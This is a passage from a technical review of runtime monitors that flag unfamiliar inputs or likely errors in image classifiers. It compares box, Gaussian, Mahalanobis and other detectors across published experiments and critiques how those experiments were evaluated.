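Henzinger and colleagues also tested the activation-pattern monitor, which they call Boolean abstraction. It worked on the 40-neuron layer used for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but building it for the 84-neuron layer took more than the 8 GB of memory available. The comparison therefore covers only two of the four datasets. The failure comes from the decision diagram rather than from recording patterns as such.

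On MNIST, the activation-pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the 10,000 test images. The reported times for the box monitor are 8 and 2 seconds, even though it watched four layers instead of one. The 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds. The box monitor was therefore slower to build but about eight times faster at checking images, which matters more once the system is in use.

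Henzinger and colleagues also tried combining boxes with the softmax detector, for example by passing every input that the boxes accepted to the softmax detector. They found no combination that was clearly better, and suggest this may be because a softmax threshold is a special case of a box.

### Layers, box sizes and other shapes

One unusual layer is enough for a warning, so monitoring more layers can only increase the number of warnings. Henzinger and colleagues tried every combination of the last three hidden layers on MNIST and found that most of the additional warnings were correct. The last hidden layer was enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, combining layers detected more of the withheld digits than any single layer could.

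One possible explanation is that a network learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. In a network that distinguishes only 0 from 1, the last hidden layer may have lost most of the information that makes a 7 unusual, while earlier layers retain it.

They also varied the size of the boxes on an MNIST network with five known and five unknown digits. Enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms while keeping as many correct warnings as possible. They chose this figure from the test results, so an engineer who had to set the enlargement in advance might do slightly worse. They could have used the same results to compare the boxes with softmax at equal false-alarm rates, but did not.

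The box is only one possible shape. Henzinger and colleagues compared it with two others on MNIST:

- A ball accepts every vector within a fixed distance of a centre. It has the same radius in every direction, but some neurons vary much more than others, so a ball wide enough for the most variable neuron is far too wide for the rest. The balls were too coarse to be effective.
- An octagon is a box with its corners cut off. For every pair of neurons, it also records the lowest and highest values of their sum and of their difference.

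The octagon can detect some of the unusual combinations that a box misses. In the toy network from the previous sections, the box accepts the point (0.51, 0.455). Its coordinates differ by 0.055, while those of the training vectors never differ by more than 0.04, so an octagon flags it. But a layer of 40 neurons has 780 pairs, which add 3,120 limits to the box's 80, and each extra limit can cause false alarms.

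Boxes on four layers detected more inputs from the withheld classes than octagons on the last hidden layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This is a sensible comparison for an engineer with limited computing time, but it doesn't show that boxes are the better shape, because the octagons used only one layer.

### Boxes for the network's mistakes

For each class, Wu and colleagues' modified box monitor, the resolution-box monitor, stores boxes around the vectors of correctly classified training images and separate boxes around those of images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor accepts inputs that fall only in a "correct" box, labels those that fall in both kinds "uncertain", and rejects all others.

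A small network in the paper shows how this interacts with clustering. Four correctly classified images produced the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two misclassified ones produced (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct vectors would contain both errors, so the monitor would label a new vector at (0.34, 0.33) uncertain. With two clusters, the correct vectors have separate boxes on either side of the errors, and the monitor rejects the new vector.

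In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,000 MNIST digits and used 10,000 unrelated clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, rather than withheld classes, as novel inputs. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of twelve clustering settings, ten digits and four layers. Building them took 2,473 seconds on a laptop, and testing them took 85 seconds.

With few clusters, the monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many novel images. More clusters greatly reduced the misses, and for most digits the false alarms increased only at the finest settings. The monitors for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9 hardly changed. Very fine clustering can make a monitor useless, because the box for a cluster with one vector contains only that vector.

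The best layer also depended on the dataset. It was the output layer for MNIST but usually the fourth from the end for Fashion-MNIST. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting the best layer, so an engineer would need to test several, preferably with novel images different from those in the final evaluation.

Their only baseline was a box monitor with the same clustering setting for every class, so the experiment doesn't compare their monitor with softmax or any other scoring detector. They report that class-specific settings could always achieve a higher F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of novel inputs detected. Part of this advantage comes from the search itself, which includes every uniform setting and so can't produce a lower score on the images used for the search.

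### A graded monitor that learns from corrections

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the yes/no verdict with a distance. For a feature vector p and a cluster with centre c, the distance is

d(p) = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

where rᵢ is half the width of the cluster's box along neuron i. If a class has several clusters, the smallest distance counts. The monitor flags the input when the distance exceeds a threshold for the predicted class, which starts at 1. Before clustering, they usually apply principal component analysis, which replaces the neuron values with combinations that capture most of their variation.

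This distance is similar to the enlargement factor of the earlier box monitor, but it is measured from the cluster's mean instead of the middle of the box. This can break the guarantee that the monitor won't flag training inputs. In the toy network, the four vectors have a mean of 0.40 on the first neuron, and their box has a half-width of 0.11. The training vector (0.52, 0.48) has a distance of 0.12 / 0.11, or about 1.09, so the monitor flags it at the initial threshold.

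The experiment extends the withheld-class design to a system that learns while it runs. The network starts with about half of the classes, and a human labels every input that the monitor flags. After collecting enough examples of a new class, the system retrains the network to recognise it. If too many warnings turn out to be false, the graded monitor raises its threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1, the monitor might wrongly flag an input at a distance of 1.4. If it had already collected twice the samples needed to learn a class, the threshold would rise to 1.2.

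Lukina and colleagues compared this monitor with the box monitor, softmax confidence with a threshold of 0.9, and random warnings. Each had a labelling budget of 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. The table shows precision, the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Graded monitor | Box monitor | Softmax at 0.9 |
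|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| GTSRB | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The graded monitor had the highest precision on every dataset except GTSRB, where softmax did best. The plain box monitor beat softmax on CIFAR-10 and, narrowly, on EMNIST, but lost on the other three. Boxes look worse here than in the earlier experiment, and largely the same researchers ran both.

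Precision should be judged against the share of inputs that should trigger a warning. About half of the inputs were novel at the start, so random warnings were correct 48% of the time on MNIST and 50% on Fashion-MNIST. The box monitor's precision was only slightly better, at 60% and 54%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a precision of 81% would fall to about 0.4% if only one input in a thousand, rather than half, should trigger a warning.

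Precision also doesn't measure misses. The number of classes learned gives some indication of them, and the graded monitor did not always learn the most. On EMNIST it learned 42 of the 47 classes, while the box monitor, softmax and even random warnings all reached 47. On GTSRB it learned 37 of 43, compared with 38 for the box monitor and 34 for softmax. A monitor that raises fewer warnings tends to collect new examples more slowly.

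The comparison can't separate the effect of the distance measure from the effect of adaptation, because the graded monitor used the human's corrections to adjust its threshold while the softmax threshold stayed at 0.9. Lukina and colleagues found that this adjustment and principal component analysis each improved precision on MNIST. An adaptive threshold might have helped the softmax detector too, particularly because that detector raised more warnings as the network learned new classes. Lukina and colleagues suspect that the network was less confident about those classes.

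The retrained networks were also less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network reached 54% test accuracy, compared with 79% for a network trained on all ten classes from the start. A warning counts as correct if the prediction is wrong for any reason, so even random warnings would often be correct for a network that misclassifies 46% of images. The detectors also triggered retraining at different times, so they were not monitoring identical networks.

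Most of the updates took seconds or minutes. On MNIST, retraining the network took 26 seconds on average and rebuilding the monitor took 59. On GTSRB, the averages were 228 and 194 seconds. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding the monitor took 2,477 seconds, mainly because Lukina and colleagues used a nonlinear form of principal component analysis that needs more computation.

In *Into the unknown*, an extended version of the work, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) also retrained the network to improve the monitor's detection. Their training objective combines the usual classification loss with the monitor's distance on the known classes, which draws the features of each class closer together. They report significantly better detection with no loss of classification accuracy. Tighter classes would probably help a Mahalanobis detector as well as a box monitor.

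### Gaussian ranges with voting

In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues repeated the withheld-class test with a monitor that tolerates a few unusual neurons (*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*). The monitor counts the neurons whose values lie within two standard deviations of their means for the predicted class, and flags the input if there are too few.

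Voting is necessary because the ranges are narrow. A neuron with Gaussian values falls outside its range about 4.6% of the time. If a layer had 40 such neurons, all independent, a monitor without voting would flag about 84% of familiar inputs. A box monitor also raises an alarm when a single neuron is outside its limits, but those limits are wider.

Hashemi and colleagues compared their Gaussian monitor only with the box monitor, using the same four datasets and network architectures as the 2019 experiment. Unlike in the earlier tests, they adjusted the voting threshold in every run so that both monitors had similar false-alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate was mostly similar to or higher than the box monitor's, and clearly higher on CIFAR-10.

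The matching has a weakness, however, because Hashemi and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of flagged inputs that are familiar, rather than the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. Suppose a test has 5,000 familiar and 5,000 novel images. Monitor A flags 500 familiar and 2,000 novel images, while monitor B flags 1,000 familiar and 4,000 novel images. Both have a false-alarm rate of 20% under this definition, but B flags twice as many familiar images. If they matched the monitors on this rate, part of the Gaussian monitor's higher detection rate could come from a threshold that flags more inputs overall.

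They also measured how the choice of layers affects the Gaussian monitor on MNIST:

| Layers watched | False-alarm rate as they define it | Novel inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| All four (5 to 8) | 9.8% | 80.0% |
| Last three (6 to 8) | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| Last two (7 and 8) | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| Only layer 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| Only layer 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| Only layer 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| Only layer 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |

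Adding layers 6 and 7 to layer 8, the last hidden layer, raised detection by six percentage points, but adding layer 5 as well brought almost no benefit and caused more false alarms. Even the best combination missed a fifth of the novel digits on one of the easiest image datasets. Hashemi and colleagues, two of whom worked at the carmaker Audi, acknowledge that both monitors sometimes had detection rates too low or false-alarm rates too high for industrial use.

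They believe the boxes track correlations between neurons, and they conclude that tolerating outliers matters more. But a box checks each neuron separately, and only the division into clusters captures some of the correlation. The experiment therefore supports voting over a rule that lets one neuron trigger the alarm, but it doesn't test a detector that models correlations properly.

### The missing rivals

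None of these studies compares its monitor with a Mahalanobis or energy detector:

| Study | Novel inputs | Rival detectors | How the false alarms compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | None | None | No comparison |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Withheld classes | Softmax at 0.9 and 0.99, activation patterns | Not matched |
| Wu and colleagues | Clothing shown to a digit classifier | Boxes with uniform clustering | Not matched |
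| Lukina and colleagues | Withheld classes | Boxes, softmax at 0.9, random warnings | Same limit on the number of warnings |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Withheld classes | Boxes | Matched by the share of false warnings |

The energy score appeared in 2020, too late for the first two studies, but the Mahalanobis detector dates from 2018. Hashemi and colleagues describe it as related work and propose using the Mahalanobis distance in their own monitor as a natural next step. Lukina and colleagues mention an earlier classifier that uses the same distance, but prefer their own method because it needs less computation.

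The omission matters most for withheld classes. A new digit or traffic sign shares many strokes, edges and colours with the known ones but may combine them unusually, and a Mahalanobis detector should be better than boxes at detecting unusual combinations. Boxes that beat a fixed softmax threshold on such images might still lose to a Mahalanobis detector, the scoring detector best suited to them.

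The networks are also small compared with those in real vision systems. Their inputs are 28 or 32 pixels on each side, and the largest box monitor in the 2019 experiment covered 826 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues expected scaling problems on larger networks and datasets, with clustering as the main bottleneck. According to *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, activation monitors that had worked on carefully prepared datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB had unexpected problems when engineers deployed them on a race track.

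## An independent test on 79 datasets with injected faults

The designers of the monitors in the previous section chose the datasets, competing detectors and settings for their own tests. In 2021, Ferreira, Arlat, Guiochet and Waeselynck tested three monitors they had not designed, including the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. They used a benchmark of 79 test sets and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. This result is far less favourable than the designers' own, partly because the studies differ in what they count as a correct alarm.

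### Injecting faults into image datasets

Engineers test fault-tolerant systems by fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose, such as a broken sensor signal, and checking whether the safety mechanism responds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to image classifiers, with unusual images as the faults and the monitor as the safety mechanism.

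Each test set in the 2021 benchmark mixes ordinary test images with images that have one kind of fault. There are five groups:

- **New classes:** images from a second dataset whose labels do not overlap with those of the first.
- **Noise:** random disturbances of the pixel values.
- **Anomalies:** severe sensor failures, such as shifted pixels or a black frame.
- **Distributional shift:** altered light, blur or other conditions, with the same objects as before.
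- **Adversarial attacks:** small changes computed to make the network fail.

Injecting faults lets the experimenter control their severity, and an altered image keeps its known label. But altering pixels can't reproduce every change that matters. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. The image quality is normal and the class is known, but the people look different from those in the training images.

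The 79 test sets are also variants of a few standard datasets, including the GTSRB traffic signs, so they are not 79 independent trials. How well a monitor suits one network's features will tend to affect its results on many of that network's test sets.

The benchmark doesn't allow test data to influence a monitor's settings, because an engineer can't know in advance which faults will occur. This rule would exclude some favourable figures in earlier papers, such as those for the 9% box enlargement that Henzinger and colleagues chose from their test results.

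### Two scores for the same alarms

The 2021 benchmark considers both whether a monitor flags the injected images and whether it flags the network's wrong predictions. Scores on these two measures can differ greatly because a network often classifies an altered image correctly and sometimes misclassifies an ordinary one.

Suppose a test set has 100 ordinary images, of which the network misclassifies 10, and 100 injected images. A monitor flags every injected image and no ordinary one, so it is perfect at detecting novelty. How well it detects errors depends on what the injected images do to the network:

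| Injected images | Network's errors on them | Errors the monitor stops | Correct predictions it flags | MCC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly brightened | 10 of 100 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 0 |
| Strongly brightened | 30 of 100 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 70 of 160 (44%) | 0.25 |
| New class | 100 of 100 | 100 of 110 (91%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0.90 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the alarms match the errors. If TP is the number of errors flagged, FN the number of errors missed, FP the number of correct predictions flagged and TN the number of correct predictions accepted, then

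MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one whose alarms are unrelated to the errors, and negative for one that flags wrong predictions less often than correct ones. Plain accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. If a network is wrong 5% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate even though it detects none of the errors.

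In the first row, the monitor detects every brightened image but is no better than a coin flip at stopping errors, because the brightening doesn't make errors more likely.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines separate measures for a monitor's benefits and drawbacks. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms. If all misclassifications are equally dangerous and every false alarm loses the same amount of useful work, each measure is a share of the test set. For the strongly brightened images, the safety gain is 15% (30 of 200), the residual hazard is 5% and the availability cost is 35%. If the goal is instead to reject novel images, the same alarms give a safety gain of 50%, with no residual hazard or availability cost.

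The assumption that all errors are equally dangerous is rarely realistic. Confusing a tree with a street lamp may not change what a car does, but missing a pedestrian could be fatal. Guerin and colleagues therefore let the experimenter assign a different hazard to each outcome, but this requires a safety analysis of a particular system, which a general image benchmark doesn't have.

### What the random result means

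A monitor that flags 20% of inputs at random will, on average, stop 20% of the errors and wrongly flag 20% of the correct predictions. A useful monitor must flag a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions.

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues explains the 2021 result in terms of errors. Most of the detectors had many false alarms and misses when they had to detect classifier errors, because some injected faults don't cause an error and some ordinary images do. The result is therefore evidence about how well the detectors prevent errors. It doesn't show that the monitors reacted to altered and ordinary images in the same way, since even the perfect novelty detector in the first row of the table would appear no better than chance on this measure.

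This explanation doesn't work for new classes. The network can't classify them correctly, so every prediction is an error and the two scores differ only on ordinary images. A monitor that does no better than chance on new classes has failed at the task it was designed for. Judging all five groups together can also hide that a monitor works well on one of them, so new classes should be judged separately from blur or noise.

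Henzinger and colleagues could reply that they designed their monitor only for new classes, and could also ask whether a test uses it as published. Their boxes cover every neuron in a layer, and the two-dimensional plot in their paper is only an illustration. Boxes built on a two-dimensional projection would lose most of the layer's information. On MNIST they also monitored four layers at once, and monitoring fewer may detect fewer new digits.

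GTSRB is difficult for box monitors too, and Henzinger and colleagues needed special settings for it because it has few training images per class. A benchmark that used the same settings for every dataset would probably produce many false alarms on traffic signs. An engineer can adjust these settings without breaking the rule against using test data, because ordinary validation images are enough to measure false alarms.

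The benchmark's results may also depend on its classifier, LeNet, a small convolutional network. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) compared softmax confidence with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to a network's outputs. Both were tested on two larger networks, VGG16 and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The detectors' performance rose almost linearly with the network's, so a weak classifier can make a detector look worse. But neither detector was a box monitor, and Henzinger and colleagues got good results on small networks, so network size can't be the whole explanation.

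### An earlier evaluation without abstraction monitors

An earlier evaluation shows that a detector can perform well above chance and still be of little practical use. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed six test cases and seven measures for comparing detectors, which they call supervisors. The cases range from handwritten characters to real driving at night and in rain. They ran a softmax detector on one case and an autoencoder on two others, so they didn't compare the two on the same data. They did not test any abstraction monitors.

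The softmax detector watched a VGG16 network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The novel images came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The AUROC was 85.7%, far better than guessing, but the other measures were less encouraging:

- With a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar images, the detector caught only 28.4% of the novel ones.
- With a threshold that caught 95% of the novel images, only 62.3% of its alarms were correct. The test had 10,000 images of each kind, so this means about 5,700 false alarms.
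- To bring the accuracy on accepted images back to 91.9%, the detector had to reject all but 22.6% of the test set. A perfect novelty detector would have accepted 50%.

Some of these figures may be too pessimistic because Henriksson and colleagues count every prediction on Tiny ImageNet as wrong. Tiny ImageNet includes animals and vehicles that also belong to CIFAR-10 classes, so the network may have classified some of these images correctly.

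The autoencoder learns to model ordinary images and gives unlikely ones a high anomaly score. Henriksson and colleagues trained it on simulated pictures of a sunny motorway and tested it on the same road in fog and on city streets. Its AUROC was 100% in both cases. However, the autoencoder uses only the image and the test included no classifier, so the result doesn't show whether fog would have caused any errors. If a classifier handled fog well, stopping the car whenever the autoencoder detected fog would be unnecessary.

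These figures are consistent with the 2021 benchmark. Most of Henriksson and colleagues' measures assess how well a detector separates familiar from novel images, often across all thresholds, whereas the random result concerns errors. The requirement to restore the original accuracy is closer to what the benchmark measures, and the softmax detector did poorly on that requirement.

### Box monitors on larger networks

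In 2023, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues tested the box monitor again in *SENA* and got a much better result. They ran 38 experiments with injected faults, using ResNets for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers) and a smaller convolutional network for MNIST. An alarm counted as correct only if the network's prediction was wrong, and the monitors could use only the training data.

The researchers compared the box monitor with detectors based on softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy, and with their own monitor, SENA. For each class, SENA keeps the most typical tenth of the feature vectors that the network classified correctly. It flags an input whose average distance from these vectors exceeds a threshold, which it sets by comparing the distances for correctly and wrongly classified training images.

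The table averages their published MCC values for each group:

| Injected fault | Experiments | Box | SENA | Softmax | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Distributional shift | 16 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

All of these averages are above zero, the value expected from random alarms. The box monitor beat all three output-based detectors in every experiment with new classes and in 11 of the 16 with distributional shift. Ferreira and colleagues used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether one method consistently outperforms another. They found that boxes and SENA differed significantly from the other detectors on new classes, and that boxes were the best method under distributional shift. However, the 16 experiments in each group share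 only two or three training datasets, so the tests may overstate the certainty. There were too few adversarial experiments for a test.

The comparison between boxes and the output-based detectors is fairly independent, because Ferreira and colleagues designed none of these methods. The results for SENA warrant more caution.

Box monitors did worse when the new images resembled the training images. The MNIST monitor scored 0.93 on pictures of sign language but 0.67 on handwritten letters. The CIFAR-10 monitor scored 0.78 on LSUN, a collection of scenes, but 0.41 on CIFAR-100, which contains everyday objects similar to those in CIFAR-10. Softmax scores also dropped, to 0.30 on handwritten letters and 0.27 on CIFAR-100.

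On CIFAR-10, boxes had their largest advantage on blurred images, where they scored 0.65 against 0.20 for softmax and 0.09 for energy. Their lead was much smaller when pixels were shuffled, at 0.37 against 0.33 for both softmax and energy, although the geometry might suggest that severe image damage would always favour boxes. All three output-based detectors beat boxes when the change was in brightness or opacity.

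The strength of the image changes helped the monitors. Ferreira and colleagues chose it so that the classifier's own MCC was between 0.2 and 0.8, so the network made many errors but did better than guessing. This excludes changes that barely affect the network, where even perfect novelty detection would not help stop errors. The 2023 test also used different networks from the 2021 benchmark, and neither test isolates the reason the box monitor improved.

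Box monitors still raised many false alarms under distributional shift. The softmax, largest-logit and energy detectors raised fewer but missed many errors. Ferreira and colleagues also found that some misclassified training images had features closer to the typical vectors of their class than some correctly classified images did. No boundary around familiar features can exclude all such errors without also rejecting correct predictions.

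SENA needs more storage than a simple box monitor. For a class with 5,000 training images and a layer of 512 neurons, it stores 500 vectors, or 256,000 numbers, while a single box takes 1,024. It must also compute the new input's distance from all 500 vectors. The two monitors have equal average results on new classes, so the extra storage and computation bring no clear benefit there.

How Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds probably put the output-based detectors at a disadvantage. They chose the threshold that best detected errors on the training images, as measured by MCC, but a trained network makes few errors on those images and is usually very confident in its predictions. A threshold that works there may accept too many errors on new data. The box monitor needed no such threshold, so the results depend on how the thresholds were set as well as on the detectors. Matching the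 detectors' false-alarm rates on held-out familiar images would separate these effects without using novel images.

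## Tests scored by classifier errors and fixed alarm thresholds

The monitors in the 79-dataset test looked no better than chance at catching the network's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), two of whom also worked on that test, nevertheless argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that errors are the right target for any monitor. They also measured how much the choice of target changes a comparison between detectors.

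### A model's scope

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true label of x. A perfect monitor accepts every input in the scope and flags every other input. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining the network changes which inputs the monitor should flag. The OOD target depends only on the training data.

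The two targets differ for unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly and for ordinary images that it misclassifies. When all the unfamiliar images show new classes, the targets differ only for the misclassified ordinary images.

The boundary between familiar and OOD inputs is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Any brightness cut-off for OOD would be arbitrary, but each prediction can still be marked right or wrong.

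*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes much the same target. A detector should accept correctly classified images, even under changed conditions, and reject misclassified images and all images of new classes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) widens the scope to inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate", which also works for networks that output measurements instead of classes.

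A drawback of scoring by errors is that a correct prediction can be luck. A network that guesses among ten classes is right about 10% of the time. If a monitor flags one of those correct guesses on a badly damaged image, that counts as a false alarm, even though few engineers would want the system to rely on the prediction.

The choice of target can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs receives five ordinary photographs, three brightened ones and two pictures of horses. It misclassifies one ordinary photograph, one brightened photograph and both horses.

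| Images | Network's prediction | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 ordinary | Right | Accepts | Flags |
| 1 ordinary | Wrong | Accepts | Flags |
| 2 brightened | Right | Flags | Accepts |
| 1 brightened | Wrong | Flags | Flags |
| 2 horses | Wrong | Flags | Flags |

Each monitor flags five images. If the goal is to detect unfamiliar images, A finds all five with no false alarms, while B finds three and raises two false alarms. If the goal is to detect wrong predictions, B finds all four and raises one false alarm, while A finds three and raises two false alarms.

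### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new classes, three had changed conditions (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three contained adversarial attacks (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD). They tested each pairing with a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

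They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging every unusual image and no familiar one. In most scenarios with new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share under changed conditions and attacks, where it also flagged many correct predictions.

This gap depends on the network's accuracy and the mix of images. If a test has equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, and the network misclassifies a share e of the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector misses e / (1 + e) of all errors. Dang and colleagues, who used the same pretrained networks to study thresholds, report DenseNet accuracies of 93% on CIFAR-10, 73% on CIFAR-100 and 88% on SVHN. At those accuracies, a perfect OOD detector would miss about 6.5%, 21% and 11% of all errors.

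The gap would be much wider in a system that rarely receives images of new classes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a new class and the network is 93% accurate on the rest. The network makes about 7,000 errors on familiar images and 100 on novel ones, so a perfect OOD detector stops only 1.4% of the errors. Such a detector could still be worth having, because an engineer can measure the error rate on familiar images before deployment and decide whether to accept it, but can't do the same for novel inputs that nobody has foreseen.

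### Six detectors under both targets

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors: the box monitor, Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence, energy, and versions of softmax and energy with ReAct. They used Wilcoxon tests to compare each pair across the 54 scenarios. The box and Mahalanobis detectors read the last layer before the output. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits.

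The box monitor had the highest recall for wrong predictions, meaning that it flagged the largest share of them, but not for unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD tests are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors.

Flagging more images can raise any monitor's recall, so the box monitor's high recall doesn't make it the best of the six. Guérin and colleagues call it the most conservative.

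The box monitor had no threshold to set, while the other five detectors used the threshold with the best F1 score, which an engineer can find only with labelled examples of the errors. That threshold also depends on which images count as targets, so the five detectors may have used different thresholds in the two comparisons, while the box monitor raised the same alarms in both. This could explain some of the change in ranking.

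Guérin and colleagues report that a simple box monitor without clustering caught 77% of the errors, averaged over the 54 scenarios, and that 68% of its alarms were correct. The 68% is less impressive than it looks, because errors are common in these tests. With 10,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 images of new classes, a network that is 93% accurate on the familiar images makes about 10,700 errors, so random alarms would be correct 53.5% of the time. Changed conditions cause fewer errors, so random alarms would be correct less often in those tests.

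These figures come from boxes built only on correctly classified training images. When Guérin and colleagues included the misclassified ones, recall fell to 75%, and precision stayed at about 68%. The drop in recall was small but consistent across scenarios. The ResNet misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but a few outliers are enough to enlarge a box. The original activation-pattern and box monitors also excluded misclassified training images.

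Scoring detectors on classifier errors doesn't necessarily favour those that use hidden features. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also scored detectors this way and found that none beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of causes of failure.

### Errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate

Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is fairer. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted 90% of correctly classified familiar images, using images that were not used to build the monitor. They then measured the share of wrong predictions each monitor caught.

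They compared three monitors. The first is their Gaussian monitor from 2021, which checks whether each neuron's value is normal for the predicted class and combines the results by vote. The second divides each class into three clusters and gives each cluster its own ranges, which combines the Gaussian monitor with an idea from the box monitor. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows part of their results for a CIFAR-10 network.

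| Source of the errors | Gaussian monitor | Clustered Gaussian | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 10.8% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 19% | 39% | 57% |
| Textures | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Changed contrast | 20.0% | 32.4% | 42.5% |
| Changed light | 15.8% | 24.6% | 34.5% |
| Blur | 5.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5.6% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

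The Mahalanobis distance caught more errors than the clustered monitor on six of the eleven test sets and fewer on the other five. It had its largest lead on traffic signs, while the clustered monitor had its largest lead on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The salt-and-pepper result fits the expectation that noise pushes individual neurons out of range. But the two methods were almost level on Gaussian noise, at 19.5% for the clustered monitor and 18.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

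The older Gaussian monitor caught fewer than 10% of the errors on seven of the eleven sets, which is no better than random alarms at the permitted rate. It used an earlier layer than the other two monitors. On the layer those two used, ranges without clusters caught only 5.2% of the errors on ordinary images, so clustering roughly quadrupled detection. Clustering lowered the Mahalanobis detector's detection of those errors from 24.2% to 20.1% with two clusters and 16.2% with three, probably because each covariance matrix is then estimated from fewer images.

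The clustered monitor caught 49.9% of the GTSRB network's errors on ordinary traffic signs, and the older Gaussian monitor caught 41.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best monitor missed three-quarters of the errors on ordinary images.

Hashemi and colleagues left out the plain box monitor because their 2021 comparison had found the Gaussian monitor at least as good. But that comparison scored monitors on detecting withheld classes, and the results of Guérin and colleagues suggest that such a ranking may not hold for detecting classifier errors.

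### Four ways to choose a threshold

Hashemi and colleagues chose their thresholds using only familiar images. Dang and colleagues asked whether examples of unusual images would improve the choice. They tested the box, Mahalanobis, softmax and energy detectors on the same three familiar datasets, two types of network and nine kinds of unusual image that Guérin and colleagues used. Applying each detector to each combination of dataset and network gave 24 monitors. As before, the monitors were meant to detect the network's wrong predictions.

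Each test combined familiar images with one of the nine threats, as Dang and colleagues call the unusual images. They split the familiar images and that threat's images in half, and used one half to choose the threshold and the other to evaluate it. They compared four sets of images for choosing the threshold:

| Images used to choose the threshold | What the engineer knows beforehand |
|---|---|
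| Familiar images only | Nothing about the threat |
| Familiar images and the threat in the test | The threat that will occur |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | Some generic threats, but not the one that will occur |
| Familiar images and all nine threats | The threat that will occur, among many others |

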